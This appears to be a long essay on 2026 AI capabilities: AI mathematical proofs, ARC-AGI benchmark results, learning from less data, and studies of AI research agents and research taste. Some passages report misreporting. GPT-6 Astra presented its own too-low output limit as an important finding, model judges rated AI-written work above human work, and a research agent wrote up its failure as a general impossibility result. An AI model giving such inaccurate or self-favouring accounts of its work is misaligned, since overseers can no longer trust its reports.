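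The gap between answers and understanding does affect how much a proof reveals about its author. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a sentiment common among mathematicians, that solving problems has always been a proxy for the real goal of furthering human understanding. Solving problems has also been a proxy for original ideas, because people can't write millions of lines of argument. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly have found an idea that made the proof short enough to manage. An AI system has less need for such an idea because it can push a known method much further than a person could, so the same theorem is weaker evidence of a new concept when an AI proves it. The rewrite reduces this difference considerably, since 76,000 lines leave far less room for brute effort than 17 million.

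New concepts may also appear only later, when someone improves the proof. McBurnett quotes a lecture in which Terence Tao argued for valuing the later stage when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". If people find a concept while simplifying Claude's proof, it will be hard to tell whether Claude already had it.

### Tao's two possibilities

Williams recounts that in March 2026 Tao explained why mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis. Tao said they were fairly sure that either "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or someone has to discover a connection between two areas with no known link. The first alternative is close to concept formation, and the second is close to recombination. So Tao already allowed that recombination might be enough, although he thought an AI-assisted proof might take until about 2050.

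The quasi-Riemann proof fits his second alternative well. The proof of the full hypothesis seems to fit it too, but there is much less evidence. On the day of the release Tao wrote that, from very initial analysis, the proof appears to use the full power of modern developments in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures and theorems linking number theory to automorphic forms. Those developments all existed before Claude. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains new ideas that will be useful elsewhere. For now, it is more likely that the proof makes a new connection, and the chain of √x theta lifts is the best candidate for something more.

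A comparison with human work may soon be possible. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI assistance. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, they can see whether a person needed a new concept to prove the same theorem.

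## How well do current systems handle unfamiliar tasks?

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because textbooks spell out the rules and the literature contains a vast number of worked examples. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail in a situation that no book describes. An ASI would face many tasks that its developers never thought of, so it would have to apply its skills to unfamiliar tasks, which researchers call generalisation.

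### Tests for a model that has read most of the internet

We learn little from the exam result of a pupil who saw the questions in advance. Language models are often in that position, because their training text may include a test's questions, its answers and online discussions of both. Test designers have four main ways around this:

1. They keep most of the questions secret and publish only a sample.
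2. They write new questions after the model's training data end.
3. They alter a known problem so that a memorised solution no longer helps.
4. They build a game without stating its rules, so the player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning.

None of these methods guarantees that a task is unfamiliar. Secret questions can resemble the published ones so closely that training a model on thousands of imitations is in effect training it on the test. New questions are often of a familiar kind. GPT-4 failed at Blocksworld when the blocks were renamed, but a better model might pass simply by recognising the old puzzle under its new names. A game with unstated rules can contain only rules that a designer thought of.

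### Chollet's grids

The best-known series of such tests is ARC-AGI, which AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. Solvers need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and space, and no two tasks share a rule.

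Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, because a developer can make a system skilled at any one task by giving it enough practice. AlphaZero's chess results, for example, don't show how well it would play a game it had never practised. Suppose two people play a card game equally well, but one learned it in ten minutes and the other took ten years. Most of us would expect the quick learner to do better at the next game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Most other definitions concern what a system can already do.

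### How the first two versions fell

AI systems took five years to do well on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Making language models larger barely helped. In 2024, the best contest entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the puzzles it has to solve. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7% on a budget of under $10,000 and 87.5% with far more computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Crowd-workers had averaged 64% on one of the public sets, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

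ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of the first version but used harder rules and often combined several in one task. People need about five minutes per task, up from half a minute in the first version. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the tasks at 20 cents each (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By Christmas, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public tasks for under $8 each by wrapping its own software around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). On December 4, 2026, the Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks, led by Yi-Chia Chen at 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

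Chollet's group thinks these scores partly reflect practice on similar puzzles, not just quick learning. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-like puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After a few million rounds, the hidden puzzles fall between ones the model has practised, and it no longer has to adapt much. The Foundation found a hint of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3. The prompt presented the grids as bare numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code. This is strong evidence that Gemini 3 had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

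### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is. The games contain no letters, numbers or everyday pictures, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To check novelty, the designers considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Only 25 of the games are public, and the other 110 are harder and deliberately different.

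The score rewards economy. If the median successful player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model gets

(h / a)²

up to a cap of 115%. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, and took four times as many actions as a person, would score 1/16 × 1/15, or about 0.4%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation examined 160 runs by the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and that both models scored below 1%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports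 that the best verified score by July was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

That was with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second setup lets a model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories, using features its developer built for the purpose. The difference is very large:

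| Model, 2026 | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. In one game, Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, whereas no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

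ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the standard setup by arguing that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the memory setup seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a person who lost that memory after every move would play badly too. The standard setup seems fairer for comparing companies.

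Results on the public games are much weaker evidence. Faisal and others have written about how much the software around a model can change its score, and NVIDIA (2026) reported raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with NVIDIA's own agent system. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% with software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. The Foundation refuses to count public scores at all. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

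### People on the same games

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who each had one attempt at a game. On the public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

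A forum user called momom2 complained that the Foundation had designed its measures to guarantee high human scores. The complaint has some merit. The baseline for each level is the median of those who completed it, which excludes people who got stuck, so a randomly chosen member of the public would score far below 100%. This bias makes the models' early failures look slightly worse than they were. It also makes the later results more impressive, because GPT-6 Astra beat a baseline that most people would not have met. With its memory features on, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

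Once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize staff had expected that even a system able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. Astra's notes used a shorthand it had made up for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next.

People are still cheaper than Astra, whose best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its players about $13 per attempt and $5 for each success, which comes to roughly $35 per finished game at a 42% success rate.

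OpenAI may have trained Astra on many similar games it made itself, and no score can rule that out. Even then, the model would have had to learn something broad enough to work on hidden games that their designers had made different from the public ones. The games are also simplified worlds, with fixed rules, no chance events, and a definite way to win. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

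### Does practice at one thing help with another?

The clearest way to test whether reinforcement learning produces general skill is to leave a subject out of training and compare the model's performance on it before and after. Zhai and colleagues did this with search agents and found no net gain in mathematics, the subject they had left out. In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzle world, by contrast, a model that had learned to change tools after repeated failure also did so at an obstacle where it had never practised this.

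The two results are compatible because that obstacle required the same procedure as the others, while the mathematics problems did not require web searches. Skills learned by reinforcement learning seem to transfer where the same procedure applies, with little sign of transfer beyond that. But each experiment trained a model on one narrow kind of task. Frontier developers train on a great variety of tasks at once, and we can't tell from these experiments what that variety adds.

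Software written by people transfers poorly too. The Foundation hired researchers to build agent software around three of the public games and then tried it on the others, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the software.

### Why ability is so uneven

GPT-5.6 Sol could settle a famous conjecture but still fail at a game that most people who tried it could finish. In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech in October, Tao (2026) attributes AI's strength in mathematics to three features of the subject. People agree on whether a proof is correct, and a computer can check it. Proofs are fully digital and require no laboratory. There is also an enormous literature to learn from. Tao argues that these features lead AI companies to prioritize mathematics over fields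 that lack one or more of them. He calls AI's performance "extremely jagged" both within mathematics and beyond it, and contrasts its success in mathematics with its results on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives a similar explanation but rejects the phrase "jagged intelligence". It argues that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough background knowledge and an exact signal of success, but are weak elsewhere because their reasoning, unlike human reasoning, depends on that knowledge. Results on the Foundation's own games have since weakened this argument. The games give an exact signal of success, but they were meant to make background knowledge useless, and within six months a model beat the human baseline.

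Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects the gaps to last. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. He thinks models become good at whatever they practise, and developers have to build that practice piece by piece. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week on each environment, which is meant to fix one failure seen in a leading model.

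Reed argues that models have nothing to practise on for most kinds of work. The internet is full of advice about raising money or running for office, but it has few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Training a model on such advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself.

Reed also doubts that developers can simulate what is missing. To know whether a model has improved, they need a test that tracks real success, and he notes that maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular coding test. In business, the evidence may not exist until customers have made their choices. Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it can't be developed inside a data centre. He concludes that AI companies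 will have to deploy their systems in one part of the economy after another.

The opposing view is that enough variety in training produces general skill. Reed mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for this by analogy with pretraining. Early language models trained on a narrow range of text could do little well beyond that text, while GPT-2, trained on a broad range of web pages, picked up some ability at tasks it hadn't been trained for. Reinforcement learning might also produce general skill once it covers enough tasks. Reed was unconvinced because he would have expected the companies to have demonstrated this if it were already happening.

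He published that in May, when the best models were still below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's result in September is the strongest evidence so far for the opposing view. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists feats ranging from designing three working electronic devices to solving two problems about black holes. This list is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic sells the model, chose the examples, and may have trained the model for several of them. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls the same model "jagged AGI", a description that partly supports both sides.

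The history of ARC-AGI fits either view. The first version remained difficult for AI for about five years, the second for less than two, and the third for about six months. Perhaps models are becoming more general, so each new kind of puzzle is easier for them. Or perhaps developers have become quicker at fixing the weaknesses a new test exposes. Scores from the week a test comes out would distinguish these explanations better than scores from six months later, because developers would have had no time to prepare. The models of March 2026 scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, although this was partly because the test kept so little of their reasoning from one move to the next. Neither explanation undermines Reed's argument about missing data. He would expect AI to master games with a definite way to win, and success at them is little evidence that it can negotiate or manage people.

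### Learning from less data

One suspected cause of poor generalisation is that models need far more examples than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. The vintage model talkie trained on over a thousand times as much text and still did poorly on the harder school science questions. People also learn by seeing and touching, and they inherit a brain shaped by evolution, but those advantages would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference.

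Some researchers use ARC puzzles to study the problem on a small scale. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. The network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. A related program rediscovered known equations in physics and biology from a small amount of noisy data.

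A system can therefore learn a lot from a little data when its designer builds in suitable assumptions. But these systems are specialized, and it is unclear whether their methods would help a general model. Vakde also points out that every concept in the test puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles, so his network never has to form a new concept.

Reed is sceptical about progress, arguing that most of the apparent gains in training efficiency came from better data rather than better algorithms, and that no gain in efficiency helps when there is no relevant data. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra started with no data about a hidden game and got what it needed by pressing keys and watching what happened, which partly answers his argument. A model may need a thousand lifetimes of text to train, but afterwards learn a small new environment in fewer actions than a person needs. This does not show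 how much a model can learn in the same way about something larger and messier, such as a company or a laboratory, where every action takes time and money.

### Learning that lasts

The other suspected cause is that a model's weights stay fixed after training. Astra's understanding of a game lasts only as long as its notes do, and finishing fifty games does not make it better at the next one.

Much of the practical work in 2026 went into helping agents keep better notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a compressed open model that ran for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents tried a few actions at a time and saved what they learned in files, which remained when an agent's working memory filled up. The files included confirmed rules, rejected ideas and small reusable programs. The system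 scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, and its developers did not train any weights on the test games. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's best paper prize with a related method, which stores a complete history of what a model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code.

Notes work well for knowledge that someone can write down, but less well for judgement gained through practice. AlphaZero's judgement of chess positions is spread over millions of weights, and no written advice would let a beginner match it. To gain that kind of skill, a system has to change its weights. Test-time training does this for the puzzles at hand, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues did it for single research problems. Making such changes permanent in a model that millions of people use is harder, because new training can damage old abilities and voids the model's certification.

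Reed also argues that researchers need a wide range of real problems to compare methods of continual learning, and he doubts that a company can find enough of them inside its own data centre. ARC-AGI-3 can't make up for the shortage, because it scores each game on the system's first encounter with it and gives no credit for improving between the first game and the fiftieth.

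## How good are current systems at research that no program can check?

A program can check whether a player has won an ARC-AGI-3 game or whether a Lean proof is valid. Most research has no such check, so people in the field have to judge whether a hypothesis about a disease deserves two years of laboratory work, or whether a machine learning paper deserves publication. Several studies in 2026 tested AI systems on open-ended research, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the best model chose experiments more than twice as efficiently as human experts. In another, experts firmly rejected both papers written by AI agents.

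### Hypotheses about scientists' own puzzles

The largest of these studies, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists to rate AI hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. It started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses from each preprint. Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle or background whose wording gave the authors' hypotheses away, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the rest. Each author received five AI hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, likely truth and their own willingness to pursue them. The 6,749 scientists who took part supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

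The more an AI hypothesis resembled the author's own, the more feasible and likely to be true the author thought it, but the less novel. In choosing what to pursue, authors gave likely truth more than twice the weight (a coefficient of 0.31) of feasibility (0.13) or novelty (0.12). A survey like this probably undervalues ideas that break with what experts expect, as Kekulé's ring did. AI hypotheses in social science received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and likely truth, although the differences between fields were small. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, however highly they rated them.

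We can't tell from these ratings whether the AI hypotheses were better or worse than human ones, because the scientists knew they were rating an AI's work and did not compare it blind with hypotheses from other people.

People and models differed most clearly in how often they proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did this much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues suspect that models learn this tendency from the scientific literature, because researchers publish positive findings much more readily than negative ones. Some authors may also have had early results that pointed to no effect, which the models lacked. Though rare, claims of absence can matter a great deal, as when Einstein developed special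 relativity without assuming an ether.

### Do the models' ideas resemble one another?

If a thousand copies of a model all propose the same hypothesis, they are worth little more than one. Bao and colleagues used a neural network to estimate how similar in meaning the hypotheses for each puzzle were, and found that chat models, which answer without reasoning at length first, tended to propose similar ones. Reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the human authors'. The measure is rough because it doesn't separate the things a hypothesis is about from the relation or mechanism it proposes.

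The sameness of a model's ideas is clearer when it has to propose many of them. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) broke 16,068 papers about language models down into 273 recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating a model. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick 300 combinations of three blocks that would make novel but feasible research. They also built a sampler that estimated, for all 3,353,896 possible combinations, how well the blocks fitted together and whether any existing group of researchers was in a position to think of the combination. The sampler chose combinations that fitted together well but that no group was likely to propose.

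The sampler's 300 ideas were more varied than those of either language model, even when the model could see everything it had already chosen. In blind ratings, people scored the sampler's ideas, on average, as high as the best of the language models' ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the chosen blocks into a written proposal in every case, so it could develop an unusual combination when given one, but it seldom picked such combinations itself. That looks more like a habit of choosing familiar options than an inability to handle unfamiliar ones. The sampler can still only recombine the 273 existing blocks, not add new ones.

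Knowing a field may cause some of the sameness. D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, made small language models ignorant of one subject, such as dental hygiene or vaccination, while leaving the rest of their knowledge largely intact. For some models they removed the subject from the training text, and for others they continued training without it until they forgot it. The ignorant models produced more novel and more useful starting ideas than ordinary models of the same size. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the subject worked less well.

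D'Ambrosio and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro develop the starting ideas into full proposals. They had to tell it to keep to the idea it was given, because otherwise it tended to replace an unconventional idea with a more standard one. The ignorant models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so we don't know whether a frontier model would benefit in the same way.

### Guessing the ideas in future papers

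Another way to test a model's ideas is to see whether it can anticipate what researchers publish after its training data end. The chance that a model will name the main idea of one particular future paper is far too small to measure by trying. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, found a way around this that resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the unknown idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which has a summary of the paper's idea, picks the right answer. If the first model had given that answer probability p, it pays

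−log₂ p bits

This is the same formula as the pretraining loss, so the lower the probability the model gave the answer, the larger its penalty. The game ends when the model proposes an idea that a third model accepts as matching the paper's.

The total number of bits, K, gives a minimum for the model's chance of reaching the idea without help. If the model draws each answer at random from its own probabilities, its chance of drawing exactly the right answers is the product of their probabilities, which is 2^(−K). Other series of answers may also lead to the idea, so the real chance is at least that high.

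On 87 prominent deep learning papers from May to September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 needed the fewest bits of the five models, with a median of 69.9. That guarantees a chance of only about one in 10²¹. Choosing at random among Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra lowered the median to 55.8 bits, so the models evidently had different strengths. The open model GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits, which makes its guaranteed chance about six billion times smaller than Fable 5.1's.

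Odds of one in 10²¹ are less discouraging than they sound, because some of the bits only identify the topic and the type of paper, and a human expert would also have almost no chance of naming the main idea of one particular future paper. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the number of bits as a threshold that models must reach before they can have good ideas. The method is more useful for comparing models. It also can't score a good idea that nobody has published.

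Artiles and colleagues tried an easier kind of forecast. They rebuilt their sampler using only data from before 2025 and had it select less than 1% of all possible combinations. The selection contained combinations from 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best figure was 3.24 times chance. Much of what a field publishes next is therefore predictable from its earlier papers, but strictly new combinations are much harder to predict.

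### From an idea to a finished paper

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, more than 100 researchers in language processing rated AI ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and the AI ideas no longer rated higher. The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the results are still a reason not to judge ideas by their descriptions alone.

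AI agents can also carry out whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was how the personas that a language model adopts are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model have changed in character since training. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

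Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for graphics chips. The authors gave the persona paper a 2 ("reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

Both projects started well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, and dropped them when the results were weak. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, began writing a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called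 this argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults while there was still time to fix them. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team also required each agent to submit a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up a failure. Still, scores of 1 and 2 are far from acceptance, and the complaints were specific, so bias is unlikely to be the main explanation.

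### Choosing experiments when the score is known

The most favourable result for AI comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test that left out much of what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. *TasteVal* was designed to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results, separately from how well it writes code. It used eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent carried it out and reported back. The model received a score for each solution and could keep improving it until it had used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

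Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each problem, and gave them the same coding agent and limits. The best expert attempt on each problem became the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" on that problem was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary.

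There were 24 experts for eight problems, so the model was compared with the best of about three people on each problem. The result is impressive but far below the standard for ASI. The experts also designed and interpreted experiments without AI help, which few researchers now do.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked how original the winning ideas were. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 solutions from 18 models into four classes:

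1. Tuned: a known recipe with adjusted settings.
2. Composed: known parts in a new combination.
3. Modified: a known part with a changed structure.
4. Invented: at least one part that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal therefore shows that a model can beat experts at recombination when it has a score to guide it, but neither side showed an advantage in invention.

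### How the results fit together

Opus 4.8, which wrote the two papers that experts rejected, also took the TasteVal test, which measures skill at choosing experiments. Its multiplier was 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.78, roughly level with the best expert on each problem. Since the same model produced both results, the difference between them must come mostly from the tasks.

In TasteVal, people had already defined the problem, chosen the relevant data and decided what counted as success. An agent with a bad idea found out from its next score. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and if it chose a test that was too easy or too small, it got no score that would reveal the mistake.

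Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by withholding the scores on four of the problems. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts used for comparison could also see their scores, and might have done worse without them too.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on tasks from its own work, which fall between these extremes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Staff graded the output by hand, giving Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had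 trouble identifying the important findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that models in the previous round of tests, in October, did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They also warned that a score of 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

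| Study | What people decided in advance | What the AI had to decide | Who or what judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The problem, the data and the measure of success | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | A scoring program |
| Bao and colleagues | The puzzle and its background | What the answer might be | The authors of the preprint |
| Hong | An assignment from Epoch's work | How to do it and which findings mattered | Epoch's staff |
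| Kirgis and colleagues | The question and the budget | Hypotheses, data, tests, when to start again and how to write it up | The authors of the unpublished paper |

The AI did better against experts when people had made more of the decisions beforehand, though the measures are too different for a firm comparison. The type of judge matters too, because a scoring program gives full credit to an ordinary idea that works, while a conference reviewer also considers whether the result is new and worth knowing.

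### Can models judge ideas themselves?

A model that could judge research as well as experts do might guide its own projects, and developers could use its judgments as training rewards. Current models are not good enough. Bao and colleagues asked several models from 2025 to rate hypotheses on the same scales the scientists used. The models' ratings correlated weakly with the scientists', never above 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The models rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly. The models also favoured AI work. On a nine-point scale for novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses 6.67 and the authors' own 4.36. Epoch saw a similar bias in November, when models preferred their own output to better work by people.

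Newer models have done only moderately well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree on 77%.

In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewers mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that deserved a firm rejection. The reviewers found the serious faults but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated serious and minor faults alike. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

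Training can help a good deal. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. When shown pairs of biology hypotheses it hadn't seen, the model picked the one the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time. By comparison, pairs of reviewers at 46 academic conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. These figures suggest that much of scientific taste can be learned from examples, though they come from different tasks and so don't prove that the model judges better than a reviewer. However, a model trained this way learns the taste of today's scientists. Those who gave the ratings preferred hypotheses that seemed likely to be true, and the model might reject the kind of idea that changes a field.

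### Missing ability, or weak judgement and persistence?

Some of the failures look like a lack of persistence. Opus 4.8 left most of its budget unspent, though it could check the remaining time and money at any point. After seeing agents commit too early in trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for longer, but the agents still stopped early, so weak prompting doesn't explain the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake when it repeated the detector project with different agent software. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

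Each generation of models has been more persistent than the last. In TasteVal, GPT-5, a 2025 model, improved its solution during the last 10 of the 40 hours in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. The even older o1 mostly adjusted the settings of its first working solution.

More reasoning also helps, so some of the shortfall comes from how people run the models. In the trial runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and produced papers so poor that Kirgis and colleagues didn't send them to the authors. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It began to write down predictions beforehand and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the uncertainty range included no gain. Simple instructions did less. When Bao and colleagues encouraged the AI judges to use extreme scores,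 their ratings spread out only slightly.

Weak judgement about evidence has been more persistent. In TasteVal, the people with the strongest runs first measured how much a result varied when they changed nothing, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was studying. Between Epoch's two rounds, which were weeks apart, the average score rose from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. The tasks in the two rounds may not have been comparable.

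The failure most likely to reflect a missing ability came after the agents' first hypotheses had failed. They needed to reframe the question or devise a stronger test of the same idea, and they did neither. Finding a new explanation after the obvious ones fail is close to abduction, which models have also done poorly at in artificial tests. Even here the diagnosis is uncertain, and Kirgis and colleagues disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into an early conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol made no novel contribution either, but it found a real dataset of the kind the question called for, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

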